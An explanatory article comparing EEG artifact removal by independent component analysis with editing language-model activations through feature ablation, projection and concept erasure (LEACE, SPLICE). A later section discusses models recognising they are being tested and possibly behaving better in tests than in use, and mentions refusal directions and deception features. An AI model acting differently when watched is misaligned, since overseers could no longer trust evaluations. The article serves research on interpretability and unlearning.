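# Removing Whole Components or Cleaning Them Selectively: Lessons from EEG for Editing the Internals of Neural Networks

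## What it means to remove a component from a brain recording or a neural network

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The electrodes also pick up voltage from the eyes, the head muscles and electrical equipment in the room, so researchers clean a recording before they analyse it. The most common method splits the recording into components, each a fixed pattern across the electrodes whose strength varies over time, and subtracts the components that seem to come from outside the brain. Researchers who study artificial neural networks do something similar. They split the numbers that a network computes internally into parts and, while the network runs, subtract a part that seems to carry something unwanted, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

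Both operations can remove wanted signal along with the suspect part, because neither kind of split is perfect. EEG researchers have worked on this problem for more than two decades and still disagree about the remedy. Whether their remedies make sense for a network depends on how closely the two operations correspond, and much of that can be worked out from the arithmetic.

### EEG and its artifacts

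In much EEG research, experimenters present the same stimulus many times and average the responses. This average, called an event-related potential (ERP), shows how the brain's response changes from one millisecond to the next.

An artifact is voltage in the recording that does not come from the brain. *EEG is better when cleaning effectively targets artifacts* (Bailey, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes the main kinds. The eye is a source of voltage, and when the eyelid moves during a blink, it causes a voltage shift at the frontal electrodes that can be far larger than the brain activity under study. Muscles in the forehead and temples add large, fast activity, above about 25 cycles per second. Sweat makes the signal drift slowly.

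In *Evaluating the effectiveness of artifact correction and rejection in event-related potential research*, Zhang, Garrett and colleagues (2024) divide the harm from artifacts into two problems, added noise and confounds. Confounds are more dangerous. If people blink more often in one condition of an experiment than in another, the averaged recordings will differ even if the brain responds the same way in both.

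Researchers can discard every stretch of recording that contains a blink, but when patients blink or move often, this may leave too little data for a study. *Removing electroencephalographic artifacts by blind source separation* (Jung, Makeig and colleagues, 2000) proposed subtracting the artifacts instead, using independent component analysis (ICA). *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) still describes conventional ICA as the most widely adopted method.

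### How ICA splits a recording and removes a component

ICA starts from a model of how the recording came about. Several sources, some in the brain and some outside it, are active at once. Each source reaches each electrode with a fixed weight, and the voltages add up. In matrix form,

$$x = As,$$

where $x$ is the list of voltages at the electrodes at one moment and $s$ is the list of source strengths at that moment. Column $a_k$ of the matrix $A$ holds the weights with which source $k$ reaches the electrodes. Anyone who knew $A$ could invert it and recover the sources:

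$$s = Wx, \qquad W = A^{-1}.$$

$A$ is unknown, so ICA estimates $W$ from the recording alone. It searches for the matrix whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible, meaning that the strength of one component at a given moment carries as little information as possible about the strength of the others at that moment. LibreTexts' *A Quick Conceptual Overview of ICA* explains that the algorithm uses no information about brains or electrode positions, and that most versions ignore even the order of the time points.

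A researcher labels each component afterwards, based on its pattern across the scalp and its strength over time. A component that is strong at the front of the head, almost flat elsewhere and full of abrupt spikes very probably comes from blinks. But many components, often a majority, do not fit a single category, according to *A practical guide to the selection of independent components of the electroencephalogram* (Chaumon, Bishop and Busch, 2015).

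To remove component $k$, the researcher sets its strength to zero at every moment and multiplies the strengths back through $A$. The other components return to the electrodes unchanged, so the whole procedure comes down to one subtraction:

$$x' = x - a_k\,(w_k \cdot x).$$

Here $w_k$ is row $k$ of $W$. The dot product gives the component's activity, and $a_k$ spreads that amount across the electrodes in the component's fixed pattern. Jung and colleagues did this with a recording from 20 scalp electrodes and two near the eyes. They found an eye movement in two components and muscle noise in three more. After they zeroed all five, brain activity became visible at two electrodes over the temples where muscle noise had hidden it.

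A blink component is never exactly zero between blinks, so, as LibreTexts points out, subtracting it from the recording changes the data at least slightly at every time point.

### A two-electrode example

Take two electrodes, one at the front of the head and one further back, and two sources, an eye and a patch of brain. The eye reaches the frontal electrode with weight 1 and the rear electrode with weight 0.2. The brain source reaches the frontal electrode with weight 0.5 and the rear electrode with weight 1. With the eye in the first column and the brain in the second,

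$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If ICA estimated $W$ perfectly, the strength of the eye component would equal the activity of the eye, and subtracting it would leave the brain signal intact at both electrodes, even though the two patterns overlap. Real estimates fall short of this. A scalp recording has far more sources than electrodes, so ICA has to lump some of them together, and Bailey and colleagues think it likely that it never separates brain from artifact perfectly. The usual word for wanted signal that ends up in a component labelled as unwanted is leakage. Suppose that a tenth of the brain signal leaks, so that the estimated eye component is

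$$\text{eye} + 0.1 \cdot \text{brain}.$$

Removing the component subtracts this quantity from the frontal electrode and 0.2 times this quantity from the rear one. The eye's signal disappears from both. The brain's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4 at the frontal electrode, a loss of 20%, and from 1 to 0.98 at the rear one, a loss of 2%. The same leak causes ten times as much relative loss at the front because the eye's pattern is strong there and the brain's is weak.

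Suppose the brain source is at 10 microvolts and a blink adds 100. The frontal electrode reads 105 and the component's strength is 101, so subtracting the component leaves 4, while the true brain signal at that electrode is 5. This is a good result, given that the blink was 20 times as strong as the brain signal there. A second later, the blink is over and the electrode correctly reads 5, but the subtraction still removes 1 and leaves 4.

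Subtracting only during blinks avoids the second error. If blinks fill 10% of the recording and the brain source is equally active throughout, the average loss at the frontal electrode drops to 2%.

| | Frontal electrode | Rear electrode |
|---|---|---|
| Brain signal before removal | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brain signal after removal | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| Loss if the subtraction runs all the time | 20% | 2% |
| Average loss if it runs only during blinks | 2% | 0.2% |

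The average makes the selective method look slightly better than it is. The frontal loss is still 20% during each blink, and blinks can coincide with the stimuli, so that the loss falls in the segments used to compute an ERP. Small eye movements between blinks also stay in the data. *Improved EOG Artifact Removal Using Wavelet Enhanced Independent Component Analysis* describes a related approach that keeps the eye component, removes its peaks and uses the rest to rebuild the recording.

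### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, passing each one through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. The activation corresponds to $x$, and the token's position in the text corresponds to a moment in time in an EEG recording.

A feature is a direction in activation space that represents a property the network tracks. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found millions of candidate features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others respond to code with security flaws or descriptions of deception.

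Networks seem to track more properties than their activations have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) described how this could work through superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. One of the paper's small networks fits five features into two dimensions by pointing them at the corners of a pentagon. Some overlap is unavoidable because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, a space has no more mutually perpendicular directions than dimensions. Changing one feature therefore disturbs others, according to *Spectral Superposition* (2026).

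ICA yields at most one component per dimension, too few for a network in superposition. The usual tool for networks is therefore the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features plus an error. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to apply it to language models. An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes how active each feature is on the activation $h$:

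$$f_k(h) = \max(0,\; w_k \cdot h + b_k).$$

The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction $d_k$ by that number and adds the results up, so that

$$h = b + \sum_k f_k(h)\,d_k + e(h).$$

The constant vector $b$ is the same for every token, and $e(h)$ is the SAE error, the part of the activation the dictionary does not reconstruct. Training balances keeping this error small against keeping the number of active features small. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Their SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could remain in the error.

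### Removing a feature

Researchers call the removal of a feature an ablation. The word covers replacing the feature's value with zero, with its average or with some other neutral value. In the simplest case, which Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, sets out for image models, the researcher subtracts what the feature contributes and lets the later layers run on the rest:

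$$h' = h - f_k(h)\,d_k.$$

This formula has the same form as the EEG one, with the feature's activity $f_k(h)$ in place of the component's strength $w_k \cdot x$ and the direction $d_k$ in place of the scalp pattern $a_k$. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) run ICA itself on the activations of three language models. They fit one map that computes component strengths from an activation and another that reconstructs the activation from those strengths. To remove a component, they set its strength to zero before reconstructing the activation, as EEG researchers do with a recording.

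Clamping is the more general operation of fixing a feature at a chosen value $c$ while the network runs, which gives

$$h' = h + (c - f_k(h))\,d_k.$$

Setting $c$ to zero ablates the feature. A negative $c$ pushes the activation past zero, in the direction opposite to the feature. Researchers sometimes use this when ablation has no noticeable effect.

An SAE feature has a threshold, so $f_k(h)$ is zero on most tokens and ablation subtracts nothing there, whereas an ICA component has no threshold and is nearly always slightly active. Ablating a feature is therefore more like subtracting an EEG component only during blinks than subtracting it continuously. Leakage can still occur. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, so ablating it would also subtract something on text about them.

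The SAE error has no equivalent in ordinary ICA, whose components add up exactly to the original recording. A researcher who edits the features and then feeds the network the SAE's reconstruction discards this error, which can do more harm than the edit. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested the effect on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The unmodified model completed 68% of its simulated tasks. When they replaced the activations at one layer with SAE reconstructions, without removing any feature, success fell to about zero at three of the four layers they tried and to 35% at the fourth, although the SAEs explained between 91% and 99.9% of the variance. OpenVLA picks each movement from a fixed set of steps, and Jin and colleagues attribute the collapse to small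 errors that make it choose the wrong step and then compound. A second robot model, which outputs continuous movements, still succeeded more than 95% of the time after the same replacement, so the damage depends heavily on the network.

The subtraction formula above avoids the problem because it starts from the original activation and leaves the error in place. Jin and colleagues use it for their actual edits, as do Tiwari, Davis and colleagues in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a study of how a language model answers true-or-false questions. The main ablation in that study removed only 5.7% of the activation vector's length on average. However, keeping the error also keeps any part of the unwanted property that the dictionary missed. In image models, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) narrows the edit further by changing only the image patches that together hold at least 80%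 of the feature's activity.

Cleaning an EEG recording changes only the recording, because the brain activity it captured is already over. In a neural network, later layers compute with the edited activation, so removing a feature can change what the network does. Researchers can also run the network on the same input with and without the feature and compare the results, whereas they can't rerun the same brain activity without the blinks.

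In both fields, the parts a method finds depend partly on its random starting values. ICA gives slightly different components on each run, and SAEs vary more. Li trained several SAEs on the same layer from different random starts, and they learned different features. Li then paired each feature with its closest counterpart in another SAE and ablated the two separately. The two ablations had nearly the same effect on the network's output in 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. A feature that a researcher labels suspect may therefore have no close equivalent in another SAE.

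### Projecting out a fixed direction

A simpler edit does without any dictionary. The researcher picks a direction $r$ of length one and removes everything that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r.$$

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to refusal. It finds the direction by taking the difference between the average activations on prompts that the model should refuse and those on harmless prompts.

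Projection reads and writes along the same direction $r$ and has no threshold, so it erases everything along $r$, including what other features contribute. ICA is more selective because its reading row $w_k$ can differ from its writing column $a_k$. In the two-electrode example, a perfect $w_k$ picks up the eye signal and none of the brain signal. Projecting out the eye's scalp pattern also removes the eye signal completely, but it changes the brain's weights from 0.5 and 1 to about −0.17 and 0.87, so the frontal brain signal shrinks to about a third of its size and flips sign.

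That is an extreme case, since the two patterns overlap a great deal. In activation spaces with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of features should be much closer to perpendicular, so projecting out one should remove less of the other. Cunningham and colleagues used a smaller edit than projection, lowering the activation along the feature's direction only until the feature was no longer active.

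### What counts as suspect in a network

In EEG, a component is suspect if its voltage comes from outside the brain. A neural network's activations all come from the network itself, so calling part of them suspect is a judgement about what that part is for. Researchers have made this judgement about rather different things.

One target for removal is unwanted knowledge. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tried to make a small Google model forget biology that could help in building weapons, by clamping features such as one that is active on text about evolution and natural selection. This is difficult because a biology student also needs to know about those topics. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) took up the same task, but discarded features that are often active on ordinary biology text before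 choosing which ones to clamp.

Harmful traits are another target for removal. Templeton and colleagues list features for deception, flattery and the pursuit of power. They warn against reading much into the existence of these features, since knowing about lies is different from telling them, and a model may use a deception feature when summarising a crime novel.

A third kind of suspect signal is the model's recognition that it is being tested, which could lead it to behave better in a test than in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could detect this recognition from the activations in at least some layers of all six open-weight models examined. The models mentioned it only some of the time.

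When a model writes that it is being tested, the component to remove may be that step in its written reasoning. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) suppresses the neurons behind such remarks in a reasoning model, QwQ-32B. The model might still have recognized the test without mentioning it, so the study also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, to tell test situations from real use. The probe's score fell too, even when the text stayed the same. This suggests that the edit changed more than the wording, though the probe was far from perfect (it scored 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is flawless).

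### Four views on a suspect component

Researchers disagree about what to do with a suspect component. Some would remove it whole, as LibreTexts recommends for blinks, though it advises restraint with most other artifacts. Others would clean only the contaminated part. Bailey and colleagues, for example, treat eye components only during eye movements and filter muscle components only above 15 cycles per second. Still others would leave the component in place and remove it only as a test. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppresses a model's awareness of evaluation to check whether that awareness had skewed the paper's measurements. A fourth option is to train the network from the start so that the unwanted part can be removed cleanly. EEG researchers cannot do this, because they can ask a participant to sit still but have no way to rearrange the brain.

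## The case for removing the whole component

Removing the whole component is the simplest of the four options. The researcher decides once whether a component is an artifact and, if it is, subtracts it from the entire recording in a single step. SCCN's *Independent Component Analysis for artifact removal*, a tutorial from the San Diego laboratory behind the EEG program EEGLAB, presents this as a way to remove blinks, eye movements and muscle activity. The case for it in EEG depends on some physical facts about the eye.

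### Why one fixed subtraction suits a blink

The eye stays in the same place in the head, and Zhang and colleagues note that the scalp pattern of a blink is constant over time. A large blink and a small one differ only in size, so the same subtraction removes both. The researcher doesn't need a blink detector, which could miss small blinks or misjudge when a blink begins and ends.

Switching the subtraction on and off also creates false jumps in the cleaned voltage if some brain signal has leaked into the eye component. In the two-electrode example, the frontal electrode should read 5 microvolts when the brain source is at 10, but the subtraction removes 1 microvolt of that because of the leak. If the researcher subtracts only during blinks, the cleaned voltage steps down from 5 to 4 when a blink begins and back up when it ends.

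These steps can bias a comparison. Suppose people blink at the moment of interest on 40% of trials in one condition and 20% in the other. The averages come out at 4.6 and 4.8 microvolts, even though the brain responded identically. Subtracting the component throughout the recording gives 4 microvolts in both conditions. This removes more of the brain response, but it removes the same amount from each condition, and most ERP studies compare conditions. Whole removal shrinks any real difference at this electrode by 20%, but it can't create a false one.

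### Luck's rule and a test on five ERPs

In LibreTexts' *Key Takeaways and References*, ERP researcher Steven Luck recommends removing only the few whole components that match well-understood artifacts, and only after establishing that they cause a problem. He is cautious because some of ICA's assumptions are false, and in practice it works best for large, frequent artifacts such as blinks. Researchers can test whether a component adds noise by comparing the measurement error before and after removing it. To check for a confound, they rebuild the recording from the artifact components alone and look for differences between conditions.

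Luck also co-wrote the study by Zhang and colleagues, which tested a common version of this practice. The team used recordings from 40 students, made with 30 scalp electrodes and three near the eyes, in experiments that measured five well-known ERPs. They removed the blink components whole, on average between one and two per person, and then discarded any trial in which an electrode still showed an extreme voltage. To check for leftover blinks, they subtracted the voltage below the eyes from the voltage above them, which magnifies blinks and cancels most brain activity.

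Blinks were a potential confound in three of the five experiments. In one of these, participants judged whether a word was related to the word before it, and they blinked more when it was. After correction, the eye signal still differed by 2.79 microvolts between related and unrelated words. Zhang and colleagues estimated that 0.14 to 0.28 microvolts of this difference reached the electrode near the top of the head where they measured the brain's response. That is less than 4% of the 8.11-microvolt effect they were measuring.

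An experiment on the brain's reaction to mistakes was more worrying. Participants blinked about equally often after correct and incorrect responses, so counting blinks would not have revealed the problem, but they blinked earlier after correct ones. Subtracting one condition from the other therefore produced a negative swing followed by a positive one, the same shape as the brain's reaction to an error. After the blink components were removed, the eye signal differed between conditions only during the brain response, and not later, when the blinks had differed most. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the correction had worked.

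Removing blink components did little to reduce noise. It lowered measurement error by more than 10% in only one experiment, the one on mistakes, which used an electrode relatively close to the eyes. Discarding trials with extreme voltages helped much more. In the word experiment, discarding fewer than 5% of trials cut the error in the size of the response by over half. Subtracting blinks thus helped mostly by protecting against confounds, and Zhang and colleagues considered it unnecessary but harmless in the two experiments without a blink confound.

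Zhang and colleagues did not design their method to measure how much brain signal the subtraction removed, but one result is reassuring. In an experiment with pictures of faces and cars, the eye signal differed by 2.13 microvolts before correction and 2.24 after it. They attribute this difference to brain activity spreading to the front of the head, so in this case the subtraction preserved brain signal even next to the eyes. They also cite studies that added simulated blinks to real EEG and found no significant loss of brain activity, but they do not assume this holds for every dataset. Bailey and colleagues are less optimistic and report distorted ERPs after whole removal.

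### How components are labelled

Removing a whole component does not require detecting individual blinks, but it still requires a label for each component. An error in a label affects the entire recording.

Zhang and colleagues used ICLabel, an automatic classifier. Its dataset contains more than 200,000 components from over 6,000 recordings, but people had labelled only about 6,000 of those components (*ICLabel*, 2019). The classifier has seven categories: brain, muscle, eye, heart, line noise, channel noise and other (*Independent Low-Rank Matrix Analysis-Based Automatic Artifact Reduction Technique*).

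Zhang and colleagues removed a component if the classifier ICLabel gave it at least a 90% probability of being a blink, and they inspected less certain cases by eye. Without the inspection, some participants would have had no component identified as a blink, so their blinks would have stayed in the data. Using the classifier alone, at a threshold of 80% or 90%, changed the statistical significance of only one result and did not change the overall conclusions.

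ICLabel learned from labels assigned by people, and its tutorial warns that even experts disagree. *A Toolbox and Crowdsourcing Platform for Automatic Labeling of Independent Components* (Soghoyan, Ledovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports frequent disagreement among its own experts. ICLabel's training recordings also came mostly from adults, and *Minimum data requirements and automated preprocessing for reliable EEG biomarkers* notes that the classifier may therefore label children's brain components "other". This matters less under Luck's rule, because eye components look much the same at all ages and an "other" label is not grounds for removal.

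Pontifex, Miskovic and Laszlo (2017), in *Evaluating the efficacy of fully automated approaches*, introduced a more direct test for blinks, a program called icablinkmetrics. It looks for a component whose activity follows the signal from an electrode near the eye, and whose removal shrinks the blinks more than removing any other component does. It does not use the scalp pattern. They compared the program with two older ones and three human observers on recordings from 92 people, each with one blink component to find.

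| Program or observer | Blink components missed (of 92) | Other components wrongly flagged (of 4,936) |
|---|---|---|
| icablinkmetrics | 0 | 0 |
| EyeCatch | 0 | 89 |
| ADJUST | 3 | 198 |
| Observer with 12 years' experience | 3 | 6 |
| Observer with 3 years' experience | 11 | 15 |
| Observer with 2 years' experience | 11 | 48 |

For whole removal, the right-hand column is the more worrying one. A missed component leaves blinks in the data, where a researcher may still notice them, but a wrongly flagged component can take brain activity with it. More than two thirds of the components that ADJUST flagged were not blinks. (Some of EyeCatch's errors may have been sideways eye movements, which a researcher might want to remove anyway.)

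The perfect score for icablinkmetrics on real recordings is not fully reliable. The true labels were unknown, so the program was scored against the choices of an expert who had helped design it, with a colleague settling disagreements. In simulated recordings, where the true labels were known, icablinkmetrics again flagged nothing wrongly. It missed 27% of the blink components, though many of these recordings were very noisy. ADJUST missed only 2% but wrongly flagged 464 other components. Luck advises removing only what is clearly an artifact, and icablinkmetrics seems to fit that advice better.

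### Erasing a concept from a network's activations

In a neural network, the researcher can often label the inputs instead of the components. To remove information about gender from a model's activations, for example, someone labels each text in a sample as being about a man or a woman, and the edit then removes whatever in the activations correlates with that label.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out how to do this with the smallest possible change. LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. Let $x$ be an activation with average $\mu$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Let $z$ be the concept, for example 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let $c$ be the vector of covariances between the coordinates of $x$ and $z$. For a yes-or-no concept, $c$ points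 along the difference between the average activations of the two groups. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the edit for a single concept is

$$r(x) = x - \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\; c.$$

The fraction estimates how much of the concept this activation contains, and the formula subtracts that amount of $c$. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ corrects the estimate for other properties that overlap with $c$. Equivalently, LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, deletes the concept's direction, and undoes the rescaling.

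After a LEACE edit, every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the concept, and so does any weighted sum of the coordinates, which is what a linear classifier uses. Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can then predict the concept better than a constant guess under the usual loss functions. They also proved that LEACE makes the smallest average squared change of all edits that remove this covariance by multiplying the activation by a matrix and adding a constant.

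Other edits offer the same guarantee, including the simple projection described earlier when its direction is the difference between the two group averages. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that this projection is identical to LEACE if the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so LEACE changes them less than the projection does.

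The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a nonlinear classifier, such as a small neural network, may still recover the concept. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so the model may still be able to use the concept even when no linear classifier can recover it.

LEACE makes the smallest change only among edits of this matrix-plus-constant form. EleutherAI, the research group behind it, later derived the smallest edit of any form that depends on the activation alone. The group also derived an even more precise edit that uses each input's true label, but it needs that label whenever the model runs. LEACE needs labels only during fitting, an advantage similar to that of an EEG subtraction that needs no blink detector.

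### When LEACE and ICA removal are the same

The resemblance to EEG goes further than that. Suppose that the activations really are a mixture of independent sources, $x = As$, where $A$ is invertible and every source has a variance of 1. Suppose also that the concept is one of these sources, $z = s_k$. Independent sources with unit variance have the identity matrix as their covariance matrix, so

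$$\Sigma = A\,I\,A^\top = AA^\top.$$

The covariance between $x$ and $s_k$ is column $k$ of $A$, which gives $c = a_k$. Since $W = A^{-1}$,

$$\Sigma^{-1}a_k = (A^\top)^{-1}A^{-1}a_k = w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is row $k$ of $W$ written as a column. The denominator in the LEACE formula is $a_k \cdot w_k$, which is 1 because $WA$ is the identity matrix. The edit becomes

$$r(x) = x - a_k\,\bigl(w_k \cdot (x - \mu)\bigr).$$

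This is the EEG subtraction from the previous section, except that LEACE sets the component to its average and ICA removal sets it to zero. The two are identical if the data average zero.

The two-electrode example confirms this. With the eye as the concept, $\Sigma^{-1}a_k$ is about (1.11, −0.56), the same as the first row of $A^{-1}$. Applying these weights to the brain's pattern of 0.5 and 1 gives zero, so LEACE removes the eye signal and leaves the brain signal unchanged. Projecting out the eye's scalp pattern, by contrast, flipped the sign of the frontal brain signal.

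The two methods use different information to compute this subtraction. ICA has no labels and must estimate all the sources at once. LEACE requires a measure of how active the unwanted source was in each sample, but no information about the other sources. An EEG researcher with a perfect separate recording of the eye could use LEACE instead of ICA. In a network, labelled examples serve as that recording, so the quality of the labels limits the quality of the edit.

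### Useful information that goes along with the concept

The result depends on the unwanted source being independent of everything else, and concepts in language rarely are. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) gives the example of a program that screens job applications. Some professions are strongly associated with gender, so erasing gender from the program's activations may make it worse at recognising professions.

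The size of the loss follows from the same algebra. Take two sources with unit variance, an unwanted $s_1$ and a useful $s_2$, and let their correlation be $\rho$. The covariance vector for $s_1$ is now $a_1 + \rho a_2$, and LEACE leaves

$$r(x) = a_2\,(s_2 - \rho s_1).$$

With a correlation of 0.8, 64% of the variance of $s_2$ is lost. Subtracting only $a_1 s_1$, as perfect ICA removal would, keeps all of $s_2$, but a linear classifier could then use $s_2$ to predict $s_1$ because the two are correlated. No edit can keep all of $s_2$ and also prevent this. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) likewise notes that when two features are dependent, preserving all of one may preserve information about the other.

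Holstege and colleagues accept the loss but try to make what survives more useful. Their method, SPLICE (later papers such as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) call it SPLINCE), gives the same guarantee as LEACE and adds a requirement. The covariance between the activations and a chosen useful property must stay exactly as it was. In the example with two sources, this gives

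$$r(x) = \frac{a_2 + \rho a_1}{1-\rho^2}\,(s_2 - \rho s_1).$$

The surviving signal, $s_2 - \rho s_1$, is the same as before. SPLICE points it in the useful property's original direction and scales it up, by a factor of about 2.8 when the correlation is 0.8. A classifier retrained on the edited activations could learn to do this itself. Holstege and colleagues proved that if such a classifier is linear and trained without a penalty on large weights, it makes the same predictions after either edit. SPLICE can help when whatever reads the activations stays fixed, as is usual inside a language model.

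They tested this on three of Meta's Llama models, using unfinished sentences about professions such as "the plumber wanted that". They measured how the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word depended on stereotype (plumbers versus nurses) and on fact (waiters versus waitresses). The aim was to erase the stereotype and keep the fact. Before editing, a one-point rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by between 3.6 and 4.0. After LEACE or SPLICE, the factor was between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 means no effect. The two methods differed in what they did to the factual score:

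| Model | Factor for fact, unedited | After LEACE | After SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLICE preserved the covariance but not the models' behaviour. On Llama 3, it recovered about half of what LEACE had lost. On both Llama 2 models, it increased reliance on factual gender beyond the level before the edit, possibly because of the scaling-up in the formula.

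The scaling can also become dangerous itself. *Hidden not Deleted* considers edits that keep one feature's direction exactly and erase another's. Such an edit must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 2.3 if the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.9, and at least 7.1 if it is 0.99.

SPLICE therefore only partly answers the objection about correlated information. It needs a label for the property worth keeping, and nobody can label everything a general-purpose language model may need. Also, all the Llama edits were at the last layer, and Holstege and colleagues report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers.

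### Removing whole features from a working model

Many SAE edits take place in middle layers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed features after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to find out which ones the model needs for tasks defined entirely within the prompt.

In one of these tasks, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to groups of words. For example, "produce" and "smell" together might stand for "find". The model sees a list that contains one of the groups among unrelated words and has to give that group's label. Hoang and colleagues looked for features that were active on at least 90% of such prompts, whatever the words were, and found nine in one SAE. They set all nine to zero at the last position of the prompt and left the SAE error in place. On prompts that the unedited model had answered correctly,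 accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. When they instead removed nine random features with similar activity, accuracy averaged 93.6% over 20 such sets.

So removing a few features entirely can disable a specific ability, at least when the SAE has isolated the right ones. With a different type of SAE on the same task, removing 25 features lowered accuracy only to 76.5%. Hoang and colleagues tested all 12 combinations of four tasks and three types of SAE, and in each one, removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. The drop ranged from 4 to 82 percentage points.

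The experiment also shows a limit to the comparison with blinks. Subtracting a component from an EEG recording changes the signals at the electrodes in the same pattern every time. When Hoang and colleagues removed a single feature in many contexts, the change at the edited layer always lay along one direction, but the change in the model's output usually did not, because later layers transformed the subtraction differently depending on the prompt. A researcher who checks a removal on a few prompts may therefore learn little about its effect on others.

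Some of the features also served more than one task. In the SAE where Hoang and colleagues found nine features for the labelling task, they found five for copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The overlap they report implies that four features belong to both sets, so removing the nine to disable labelling would also remove four of the five selected for copying. None of the nine was among the 2,828 features found in the same SAE for recalling which country a city is in.

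## The case for cleaning only the contaminated part of a component

Most of the harm from removing whole components comes from those that mix wanted and unwanted activity. Selective cleaning keeps such a component and subtracts only the part that looks contaminated. This requires a way to find that part, and EEG researchers have tried several since 2006.

### From wavelets to time windows

Castellanos and Makarov proposed wavelet-enhanced ICA in 2006. It uses a wavelet transform to rewrite a component's signal as a sum of short, wave-like pieces, each tied to one moment and one range of frequencies. Blinks are much larger than brain activity, so their pieces are larger too. The method estimates the artifact from the pieces above a threshold, subtracts it from the component and projects the rest back to the electrodes.

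The original method applied this subtraction to every component, including those that carry mostly brain activity. Bailey and colleagues concluded from earlier work that this removes a considerable amount of brain signal. Later versions treat only components labelled as artifacts, but the subtraction can still remove brain signal between blinks, whenever that signal exceeds the threshold in a treated component.

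DelPozo-Baños and Weidemann (2017), in *Localized component filtering for electroencephalogram artifact rejection*, added a limit in time. Their program tracks how large a component's voltage is and how fast it changes, and smooths both measures over 0.2 seconds. It marks a moment as contaminated if either measure is more than one standard deviation above its usual level, and also marks the 0.1 seconds on each side. It then blends the original component $C$ with a cleaned version $P$ from some other program:

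$$Q(t) = M(t)\,P(t) + \bigl(1 - M(t)\bigr)\,C(t).$$

$M(t)$ is 1 where the program found an artifact and 0 elsewhere, with a short, smooth transition. Without another cleaning program, $P$ is zero. The formula rearranges to $Q = C - M\,(C - P)$, so the method subtracts what the other program would have removed, but only during the marked periods.

Whole removal and its selective alternatives for blinks therefore all fit one formula,

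$$x'(t) = x(t) - a_k\,m(t)\,u(t),$$

where $u(t)$ is the estimated artifact in component $k$ and $a_k$ is the component's scalp pattern, as before. The weight $m(t)$ works as a gate, a test that decides at each moment whether the removal applies.

| Method | Estimated artifact $u(t)$ | Gate $m(t)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole removal | The entire component | Always 1 |
| Wavelet-enhanced ICA | The large wavelet pieces | Always 1 |
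| Localized component filtering, used alone | The entire component | 1 during bursts, otherwise 0 |
| Bailey and colleagues' targeted method | The large wavelet pieces | 1 during eye artifacts, fading to 0 |

DelPozo-Baños and Weidemann tested the time limit on 47 simulated recordings in which they knew the true brain signal. They added the limit to wavelet-enhanced ICA and to ADJUST and FASTER, two programs that remove whole components.

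| Program | Brain signal kept | Brain signal kept with time limit | Artifact left | Artifact left with time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASTER | 76.0% | 97.6% | 22.6% | 24.1% |
| Wavelet-enhanced ICA | 71.7% | 85.0% | 34.7% | 35.9% |
| ADJUST | 96.8% | 99.0% | 30.2% | 34.8% |

FASTER gained the most. It had removed about 11% of all components, and the time limit recovered most of the lost brain signal while letting almost no artifact back in. ADJUST had removed only 2% of components, so it had little brain signal to recover, and for each percentage point of brain signal the time limit saved, it let two percentage points of artifact back in. The benefit of selective cleaning in this test thus depended on how freely a program labels components as artifacts. DelPozo-Baños and Weidemann suggest that with a time limit in place, a researcher can label more components as suspect, because a wrong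 label no longer removes the whole component.

The method works only on artifacts that come and go, as the paper acknowledges. Hum from power lines contaminates a component all the time, leaving no clean periods to preserve, so the paper recommends filtering such a component or removing it whole.

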